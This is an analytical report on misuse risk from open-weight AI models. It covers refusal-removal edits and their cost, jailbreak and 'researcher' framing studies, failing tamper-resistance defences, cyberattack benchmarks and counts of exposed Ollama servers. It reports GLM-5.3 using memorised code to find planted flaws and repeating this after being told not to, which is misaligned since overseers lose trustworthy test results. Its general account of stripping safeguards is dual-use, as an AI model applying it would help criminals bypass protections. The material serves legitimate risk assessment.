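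The edit took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Only one person has to pay this, because anyone can copy the result. The sum is very little for a ransomware gang, and petty fraudsters, for whom it is a lot, can use a copy of someone else's altered model. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

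Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, Anthropic could try only the cover story on Claude, and it failed. The other two techniques were impossible because Anthropic's API does not let users write the model's reasoning or change its weights. The comparison fairly describes what an outsider can do to each model, but it does not show whether Claude's refusals would survive any better if somebody had its weights. Vonk also points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion that closed models are safer.

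Whatever protection Z.ai added during its two-week delay, Anthropic's edit removed nearly all of the refusals.

### Models that comply without any alteration

Some unmodified models do harmful work, and how often they do it depends heavily on how a tester phrases the request. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached mixed conclusions about GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. Testers wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The testers also gave it ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on a known software flaw, step by step, but mentioned no criminal purpose, and it refused none of them.

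It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its service. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with their classifiers switched on. This comparison is realistic for someone choosing between a download and a hosted service, but it is a poor guide to which company trained its model better. CAISI did not test any copies with the refusals removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

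The safety organisation SaferAI got a less mixed result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 might look fairly safe from CAISI's 30 requests alone, but the two results are consistent if the model mainly refuses requests that openly state a bad purpose, which a criminal has no need to do.

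Other large open-weight models did no better. CAISI and its British counterpart AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of tests on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

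In a 2026 pilot benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested how the stated purpose of a request affects whether models comply. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models complied 17 percent of the time when the request stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent of the time when the same request came from a supposed researcher. Each test was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user could probably get the models to comply more often.

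The pilot also shows how a count of refusals can overstate how often models withhold dangerous content. The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway, and a grader that looks for apologies could record those responses as refusals. Outsiders had altered two of the models to remove refusals, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, but two models are too few to show how altered models behave in general. The pilot is weak evidence about fraud, because the 26 kinds of misuse it covered, out of 152 on the organisation's list, all concerned terrorism.

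### What a compliance figure can hide

A model can comply with a request and still give little help. CAISI measured how much relevant detail GLM-5.2's answers contained, and found that the best jailbreak for hacking requests tended to reduce that detail. Measuring only compliance would have missed this. Editing a model to remove its refusals may also make its answers worse.

In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, Orr (2026) describes how the security company Alice removed the refusals from six models and gave each 110 dangerous prompts, some of them about phishing and malicious software. The altered models complied with 96 to 100 percent of the prompts. Alice concluded that any teenager can now get detailed instructions for making a drug or a bomb. Orr reports no check of whether the instructions were correct or whether the models had kept their abilities. The figures are good evidence that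 the refusals were gone, but they can't support the claim about teenagers. Alice also sells protection against dangerous AI, which gives it a reason to present the results dramatically.

Orr adds that the strength of a model's original safety training seemed to make no difference to how well the removal worked. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a larger comparison, tested several removal methods on older and newer models in four families and found differences between models. After one method, the newer Olmo model still refused 65 percent of harmful requests, against 3.6 percent for its predecessor. After a different method, the newer Gemma refused only 0.6 percent, against 26.6 percent for the older one. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the difference between old and new could be due to chance.

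The removal process involves a random search, so the same method applied twice to the same model can leave different numbers of refusals. In this study, results typically varied by about 9 percentage points between runs. Self-published scores for altered models therefore call for caution, because a maker can run the process several times and upload the best result. The maker also chooses the requests and the grader, and may test the model on the same requests that guided the removal. "Refuses 2 out of 100" on a download page may be true of those 100 requests, but the model may refuse others more often. The score also doesn't measure any ability the model lost when its refusals were removed.

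It also matters how often the model refused before it was altered. If two models each comply with 97 of 100 harmful requests after an alteration, but one complied with 5 before and the other with 90, the alteration added 92 answers from the first model and only 7 from the second. In the study of 21 models, one version of Mistral 7B scored 0.64 for harmful answers before any alteration. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's ten exploit tasks, so a criminal who wanted that kind of help would have gained nothing by removing its refusals.

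Removing refusals often helps fraudsters just as little, because an unaltered model will write innocent-looking messages anyway. It makes more difference for openly criminal requests, such as one for a page that imitates a bank's login form and sends the passwords to a stranger. It also saves the fraudster the trouble of disguising each request.

### Can developers make refusals harder to remove?

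Developers have tried two main approaches: filtering the training data, and training the model so that later tampering works badly.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main study to find that filtered models can withstand thousands of steps of retraining. Filtering looked like the more promising approach after it was published.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes what the result means, arguing that the number of retraining steps a model withstands depends partly on how the model is written down. For example, the program that estimates a flat's rent at 20 per square metre could store the weight 0.02 and multiply it by 1,000, or store 20,000 and divide it by 1,000. Both versions give the same rents. Adding 0.001 to the stored number raises the first version's estimate to 21 per square metre but leaves the second's at practically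 20. A tester who counted such small steps would call the second version highly resistant, although it contains the same information. Anyone who noticed the division could take larger steps.

The researchers applied this idea to language models. With few resources, they rewrote an unfiltered model in a different form that showed the same apparent resistance to tampering as the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once testers account for this effect.

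The criticism is about how hard it is to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge. The model may still lack that knowledge when released, so someone who downloads it and asks questions without retraining it would not get the knowledge. The dispute hardly matters for fraud, because filtering can't prevent it.

A related approach, called unlearning, tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these techniques have tended to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers have reversed the effects of leading methods by retraining models on as few as ten examples unrelated to that knowledge.

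One well-known method of tamper-resistant training, TAR, simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model's weights so that tampering does less damage. Hossain and colleagues tested a published Llama model trained with TAR. Its worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's. But even before any tampering, its exam score was about 18 percent instead of 45, so few people would choose it for everyday work.

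The team also applied seven defences to three models themselves. None reliably withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. On two of the models, four defences left the average score for harmful answers within 0.04 of the undefended model's score.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack, in which the attacker could retrain for at most 64 steps and only 2 percent of the examples were harmful. A defence called Booster, which the team had tuned for this situation, cut the score for harmful answers from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Such a defence might help a business that retrains a model on data with a few bad examples. It failed against a full-strength attack, however, and a criminal can retrain for more than 64 steps.

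Many of these defences also guard against the wrong attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that TAR and a similar method, SEAM, assume that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. If the model already has the ability but refuses to use it, the attacker can edit out the refusal or supply the start of an answer, without any retraining. Nobody had previously tested the two defences against these attacks. Adding another defence to TAR made a Llama model relatively more robust to both retraining and editing.

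The newer Olmo model kept 65 percent of its refusals, so an attack can fail on a particular model. But an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so a developer has to defend well against all of them. A defence that made removing refusals ten times as expensive would still deter some people. For GLM-5.3, it would raise Anthropic's estimate of the cost for an experienced team from $1,200 to $12,000.

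### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards and tested how dangerous the model could then become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it gave the model tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, it had the model practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text.

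The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with other open-weight models and concluded that it might add slightly to the biological abilities already available. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

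The method avoids the main weakness of refusal tests because it measures what an altered model can do rather than whether it complies with requests. The team also went beyond removing refusals by adding skills that the original model lacked. Few criminals could match OpenAI's equipment and staff, so a low score for its altered model is fairly good evidence that others could not have achieved much more at the time.

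But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result reflects the models and methods available in 2025. By the autumn of 2026, people could download models far better at hacking than gpt-oss. Better training methods or tools might also make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI could. The test did not cover fraud.

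## Testing how much a downloaded model can help an attacker

The best open-weight models can now do hacking work that only hosted models could do four to seven months earlier, according to tests that AISI published in July 2026. Such tests give a model a task and check what it achieves, so they are better evidence of ability than a count of refusals. But the models that did best are too large to run on a home computer, and they attacked targets that nobody was defending.

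### Short tasks and simulated networks

Testers measure a model's hacking ability in two main ways: short tasks and cyber ranges. A short task is a single problem whose answer a program can check. For example, the model might get a small program that asks for a password, and have to work out the password by taking the program apart. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers with deliberate weaknesses. The model starts with access to one machine and has to reach a goal several machines away, such as a customer database.

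Ranges are harder because the chance of failure grows with each step. A model that succeeded at each of 32 steps 90 percent of the time, and could not retry any of them, would finish the whole attack only about 3 percent of the time (0.9 to the 32nd power). In practice a model can retry a step, but it has to notice that the step failed and keep track of what it has already found.

### AISI's comparison of open and hosted models

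AISI gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 required one to three years of experience in security, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. The tasks included finding flaws in software, breaking into websites and cracking encryption. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

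AISI then looked for hosted models with about the same success rate and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In similar AISI tests, open models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, although its general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

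The lag was longer on AISI's ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been among the best at hacking.

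AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't stick to a long plan.

Kimi K3 got further on the same network a few weeks later. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of its ten runs. The two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. Because Kimi K3 had only ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access.

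A lag in months does not measure how much weaker open models are. If hosted models have just improved suddenly, an open model can be only four months behind and still be far less capable. Hosted models improved this way in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would improve as much.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview at building exploits

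Finding a flaw in a program is a different skill from writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do what an attacker wants. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Evidence about exploits suggests that GLM-5.3 repeated much of that ability in less than five months.

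Fasano and colleagues reported in September that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12.2 and 13.7 percent.

Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Across both models, 106 of 820 attempts succeeded, or 12.9 percent. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 ÷ 410), or about 2.3 points. Two equally good models would then show a gap at least this large in more than half of comparisons. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from Mythos Preview doing about 3 points worse to it doing about 6 points better.

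Even that interval is probably too narrow, because repeated attempts at one bug are not independent. A model that has exploited a bug once will probably do it again, and one that has failed nine times will probably fail a tenth. If each model made ten attempts at each of 41 bugs, and either always or never succeeded with a given bug, its 410 attempts would give only 41 independent results. The margin of error would then grow from under 5 points to almost 15. Comparing the models bug by bug would remove some of this uncertainty, since both would face the same easy and hard bugs. The totals alone support the claim that GLM-5.3 is in the same class as Mythos Preview, but they can't show that the two are equal.

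Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, which found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by having it practise in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from further training rather than a larger model.

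### Why Z.ai's scores can't be set beside Anthropic's

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai itself gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4 percent on a test called ExploitBench, and Mythos 5 a score of 78.0 percent. The 54.4 percent measures something different from Anthropic's 12.2 percent, so the more than fourfold gap between them doesn't show that Z.ai exaggerated.

ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code on websites. The model submits an exploit, and a program runs it and tests what it can do. The Decoder describes a scale of five tiers, from triggering the bug up to running any command on the target, with a maximum of 16 points per bug. Z.ai's 54.4 percent is a share of the available points, which include points for unfinished exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent without gaining full control on any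 bug. Anthropic, by contrast, counted only exploits that worked.

Z.ai also compared GLM-5.3 with a stronger model, Mythos 5, which came out two months after Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can therefore be far behind Mythos 5 and still be close to Mythos Preview.

Scores on ExploitBench also depend on who runs it and how. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body separate from the British AISI, tested GLM-5.3 in October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports its results along with those of other testers:

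| Who tested GLM-5.3 | Average score out of 16 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first test | 0.61 | Settings that did not suit the model |
| Japan's institute, second test | 8.34 | Corrected settings, one attempt per bug |
| Z.ai | 8.70 | The developer's own test |
| CAISI | 9.8 | Best of three attempts per bug |

The Japanese institute's first result made GLM-5.3 look much worse than its predecessor. When the institute checked its records, it found that the model had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 bugs. The fault lay in the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and returns the results of its actions. The institute made three changes to the harness, including one to whether the model got its own earlier reasoning back at each step. The model then submitted work on every bug, and its score rose almost fourteenfold. The institute could not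 say how much each change had contributed.

CAISI's corrected score is close to Z.ai's, which suggests that Z.ai reported its model's performance fairly. CAISI's higher score used the best of three attempts, which raises any model's average, so it does not show that CAISI found a better way to use the model.

GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight bugs in the second Japanese test, Claude Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. Four weeks earlier, the same institute had reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That report covered GLM-5.2 but not GLM-5.3, whose weights had already been public for five weeks.

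Z.ai's other main figure came from CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. A near tie between scores this high may hide a real difference in skill. The research group Epoch AI found that several older tests understated the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview because both models scored near the maximum.

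### Irregular's scenarios and the remembered answers

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of 13 scenarios based on real incidents and completed three at least once. In those three, it started from one compromised application and moved through a simulated network to the target data, writing and repairing its own tools along the way. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

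Requiring a model to succeed "at least once" is a generous standard. It shows that the model can complete such an attack, but not how often it fails, which a criminal also needs to know.

The cheating in Pogorelec's headline happened in different tests, in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. GLM-5.3 had apparently been trained on the original programs and could reproduce parts of them from memory. Comparing a memorized original with the altered version reveals the planted flaw, because that is where they differ. Memorized code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of them the model had already found the flaw.

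At first, no rule forbade the model from writing out code from memory. Irregular then ran separate tests in which it told the model not to do this, and the model repeatedly did it anyway. Irregular had also seen hosted models use remembered code to find flaws.

A high score for finding planted flaws may therefore exaggerate how well a model would find unknown ones. An unnoticed flaw is also in the original program, so remembering the original does not reveal it. Memory could be more useful for attacking a company that runs an outdated program, if the model remembers the repaired version. The cheating does not cast doubt on the three completed attack scenarios, which are separate evidence.

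### What an attack costs

Open-weight models are much cheaper to run than the hosted models they match. AISI put the price of one full-length run on a cyber range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

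These prices are per run, and a cheap run may achieve nothing. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs would help if the model failed at random, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

In the Japanese test, running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench bugs cost about $679, or $16.57 per bug. GLM-5.3 needed more tokens than Opus 4.8 to make initial progress on a bug, but its tokens were so much cheaper that this progress cost about half as much. According to gentic.news, running the same test with Mythos Preview cost $36,428. Differences in the number and length of attempts may explain some of that gap.

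Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), an automatically written news summary, reports an even cheaper case from Anthropic's tests, in which the smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Flash's weights were already public during Z.ai's two-week delay, so the delay withheld less than it appeared to. However, one success does not show how often Flash would succeed.

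All these figures are based on what companies charge for access to models on their servers. An attacker who wants to stay out of a hosting company's records needs separate hardware. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion weights, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and GLM-5.3 is about as large. Running either takes a server with several data-centre processors, which few petty criminals could pay for. The test results are weak evidence about the small models that researchers find on exposed hosts.

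### How real attacks differ from the tests

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a real company network in several ways. No security staff respond to the intrusion, no software blocks it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The test's builders also made sure that a route to the goal exists, while a real attacker may find none.

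ExploitBench has similar gaps. It runs V8 by itself, while Chrome runs V8 inside a sandbox, a further layer of protection that an attacker would also have to escape. The Japanese institute warns, according to 日本時事新聞, that taking control of V8 in the test is not the same as taking over a browser or a computer. The test also uses known bugs, which may have been described in the model's training data, and users with an up-to-date browser are safe from them.

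Other features of the tests probably make open models look weaker than they would be in the hands of a determined attacker. AISI did little to tune the models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The Japanese institute's first score shows how large such an underestimate can be. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared open-weight models with Claude Opus at finding bugs and found that a good harness made up most of the difference.

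An attacker can also use several models together. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested two open-weight models on ten break-in scenarios. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 but approached the scenarios differently, so the two together were more capable than either alone. A skilled person can also take over where a model stalls, so a model that reliably reaches step 11 of 32 still saves them hours of work.

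The comparison with hosted models is also less relevant to criminals because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outside safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public gets these models with the safeguards on. A criminal has to choose between GLM-5.3, whose refusals Anthropic bypassed in most attempts, and a stronger hosted model that may block the request. For openly malicious hacking, the open model could be more useful even if it is months behind.

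When GLM-5.2 came out in June, the evidence from real attacks was less impressive than the laboratory results. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks were not very good. Baker thought most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. GLM-5.3, released two months later, does much better in tests, but a better model does not by itself give its users that skill.

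### Why hacking scores say little about fraud

None of these tests measures how well a model can defraud people. Most of the skills they cover, such as exploiting a browser bug, aren't used in invoice or romance scams.

In the same Axios article, Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon said that criminals could download GLM-5.2 and use it to produce phishing emails and fraud scripts. Few would need a model with 750 billion weights for that, because one that fits on a laptop can write a convincing email. A fraudster might prefer the small model even though it would probably fail most of AISI's expert tasks.

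A test of how useful a model is for fraud would have to measure, for example, how many people respond to its messages compared with a fraudster's usual template, or how long it can keep up a false identity before the victim becomes suspicious. The test would also have to count the hours of work the model saves.

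## Counting exposed servers and models with refusals removed

On a typical day in 2025, strangers could probably use the internet to reach about 25,000 computers running open-weight models. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with their refusals removed. These counts indicate how much opportunity criminals have, but they are very little evidence of whether criminals use it. The counts also depend heavily on the method, and the best-known count of exposed computers, 175,108, is seven times the daily figure.

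That number comes from *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet and records which computers respond.

### How a private server becomes public

Ollama is a free program that runs open-weight models on the user's own computer. By default, it accepts requests only from that computer, but an owner may change this setting to use the model from a phone or share it with colleagues. If no firewall blocks outside connections, anyone on the internet can then use the model, unless the owner has also set up a password check, which Ollama does not require by default.

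Ollama's default settings do not expose the server, contrary to what HackingPassion, a security blog, told its readers. Somebody has to open it, though many owners probably don't realise how far they have opened it. Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a blog post from 2026, puts much of the blame on hosting companies, which advertise servers for running models and publish step-by-step guides but say little about security.

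Strangers who find an exposed host can usually query its models, delete them, or add a new one with their own system prompt. A suspicious system prompt on an exposed host may therefore have been written by someone other than the owner.

### What the scan could read

A scanner sends a short request to a huge number of internet addresses and records the responses. When Ollama responds, it lists the installed models, their sizes and what each can do, and sometimes includes their system prompts. The scan does not capture what people ask the models, what the models reply or who owns the server. SentinelLABS could not determine what type of network the host was on for nearly a fifth of its records.

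Over 293 days, the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries, counting one observation each time the scanner found a host. About 30 percent of the hosts were in China and 20 percent in the United States. More than half were on the networks of fixed-line internet providers, which serve homes as well as businesses.

Most hosts ran small models. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights. Censys had found much the same in a separate scan in September 2025, described in its *Ollama Drama* (2025). About 87 percent of the models running at the time took up less than 10 gigabytes and about 0.2 percent took up more than 200, so models as large as GLM-5.3 are very rare on exposed hosts.

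SentinelLABS also found that 48 percent of hosts advertised "tool calling", the ability to ask other software to do something, such as search a database or run code. It treats this as the most serious risk, because a stranger might get such a system to reveal private files. But many recent models can write a request for a tool, and Ollama reports that ability whether or not anyone has connected a tool. The 48 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of hosts where a stranger could reach other software through a model that advertises tool calling, and the true share may be much lower.

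### Why 175,108 hosts were never online together

The total includes every host that the scanner found at least once in 293 days, so a server that was open for one weekend counts as much as one that was open the whole time. SentinelLABS saw 36 percent of the hosts, about 63,000, only once. Another 13 percent, about 23,000, accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations.

Changing addresses probably inflate the total too. Scanners normally tell hosts apart by their internet addresses, and many home internet providers change a customer's address from time to time. A home computer that got a new address every two weeks could appear as 21 different hosts during the study.

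The scans recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanner found each available host about once a day, roughly 25,000 hosts were online on a typical day. The persistent hosts fit that assumption, since they averaged about 240 observations each over that period.

SentinelLABS calls these observations "activity", but they measure how often the scanner found a host. A host that it found 240 times may have been unused the whole time. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* attributes most of the activity to "transient" hosts, but in the study, persistent hosts accounted for most of it.

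### What other scans found

Other one-time counts mostly support the lower figure. Censys found 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025. Over half were in one Amazon network, and most of those offered at least 49 services each, which is very unusual for a real server. Censys suspected these were honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do. Leaving out every host with more than 45 services cut the total to about 10,600. SentinelLABS does not mention a similar correction to its count of 175,108.

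Decoy servers can look convincing. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) describe running four of them for 84 days. The decoys listed several models, including one with 70 billion weights, but ran none. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, mostly from automated programs checking what the server was and which models it had. One address sent 63,690 of them. Some visitors tried to break in or use the supposed models, but counting requests would greatly exaggerate their number.

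In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) report a much higher count from FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, which listed 155,423 Ollama servers in April 2025. The index may have included servers that were no longer online, which would explain why the figure is closer to the long-term totals than to the other one-time counts. Their total of 320,102 exposed "LLM services" may also be too high, because it includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that many people use without a language model.

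| Who counted | When | What they counted | Ollama hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Entries in FOFA | 155,423 |
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | Entries in Shodan, a similar search engine | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts found on one day | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Hosts found at least once | 175,108 |
| Insecure Stack | April 2026 | Entries in Shodan | More than 25,000 |
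| Elzer and colleagues | 2026 | Entries in Shodan | Nearly 20,000 |

Elzer and colleagues also cite a study that found 152,137 hosts over 362 days, close to SentinelLABS's total.

It is hard to tell from the table how fast exposure is growing. Insecure Stack repeated Cisco Talos's search seven months later and found 22 times as many hosts. It acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, but argues that this can't explain the whole increase. However, Censys found 21,100 hosts in the same month that Talos found 1,139, so most of the apparent growth probably came from better detection. HackingPassion reports an even larger increase, from about 1,000 hosts in mid-2024 to 175,000. The first figure is a one-time count and the second is a total over 293 days, so they don't support its claim that the problem "grew 175 times".

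A host that responds to a scanner may also be of little use to a criminal. Censys sent two harmless questions to the 10,600 hosts that it thought were real, and only about 1,500 answered either one. Some of the others may have been too slow. Intruder, a security company, sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 servers that listed a model, and 31 percent replied. When Insecure Stack sampled 254 hosts in the European Union, between 8 and 12 percent had a model loaded and ready at any given time. An idle host can usually load a model when a request arrives, so that last figure is a better measure of how often owners use their models than of what a stranger could do.

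Even 1,500 working hosts are useful to someone who wants to write a million spam messages. The hosts' owners pay for the hardware and electricity, and no AI company sees the requests.

### How many hosts showed signs of harmful intent

SentinelLABS found that 201 of the 175,108 hosts, or 0.11 percent, had standard "uncensored" system prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules.

The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only some of the prompts and counted only standard wordings. An owner who has installed a model with its refusals already removed also doesn't need a prompt telling it to answer everything. But a model given such a prompt may still refuse, and the prompt doesn't show what the owner intends, since a fraudster and a writer of violent fiction might use the same one.

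Another figure from the study, 7.5 percent, is easier to misquote. According to a Reuters article that the insurance magazine Carrier Management republished, the researchers could see system prompts in roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5 percent "of those" could potentially enable harmful activity. Out of every 1,000 models observed, about 250 had visible prompts and about 19 of those prompts caused concern, which is 1.9 percent of all the models observed.

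The 1.9 percent isn't an estimate for all exposed models either, because nobody knows what the 750 hidden prompts contain. The overall share would be 7.5 percent if they resembled the visible ones, but the two groups may differ. Some hidden prompts could be missing simply because a model with no special instructions has nothing to display, and criminals may take more trouble to hide their prompts.

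Reuters gives the 1.9 percent as a share of models, so it would also be wrong to apply it to the 175,108 hosts and conclude that 3,300 of them are dangerous. Many hosts have several models and a few have 20 or more, so one owner with an unusual collection could affect the figure as much as 20 owners with one model each.

The researchers' categories included hacking, scams, theft of personal data, hate speech, violent content and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. Only some of these involve crime for gain. The researchers also had not seen a conversation, a victim or a payment when they judged that an instruction "could potentially enable" such uses.

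### How a possible crime became a reported one

Reuters began its article by saying that criminals "can easily commandeer" these computers, which fits the evidence. It also quoted Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, who said people were clearly using this spare capacity, some of them for "obviously criminal" purposes. He may have had unpublished evidence, but the published study describes no crime. Its section on security threats explains what an attacker could do with an exposed host.

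The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents. *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, its entry on the study, states that thousands of models "are being exploited by hackers" for scams, phishing and other crimes. Reuters, however, had written of potential illicit uses across thousands of deployments. The OECD also classifies the study as an incident with "realized harms", while acknowledging that the article describes no single incident.

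The entry is labelled as AI-written and carries a notice that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view. A chart of incidents per month would show neither warning, and someone who used the database to measure criminal misuse would count a scan of the internet as an actual crime.

### Thousands of altered models, many of them copies

Altered models on Hugging Face are easier to count than exposed hosts because their makers usually advertise the change in the name or description. In May 2026, NPR reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on the site, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports more than 6,500 altered models for July. His figure also includes models with other labels, such as "uncensored", so the difference between the two figures does not show how many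 models people added in those two months.

The number of altered model files can grow faster than the capability they give criminals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original altered models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies of such models, an average of 2.4 per original. Most of the copies are compressed versions that run on home computers. If a hobbyist alters the ten newest Qwen models, the count rises by ten, and then by about 24 more as others repackage them, but a fraudster who wants a model that never refuses needs only one.

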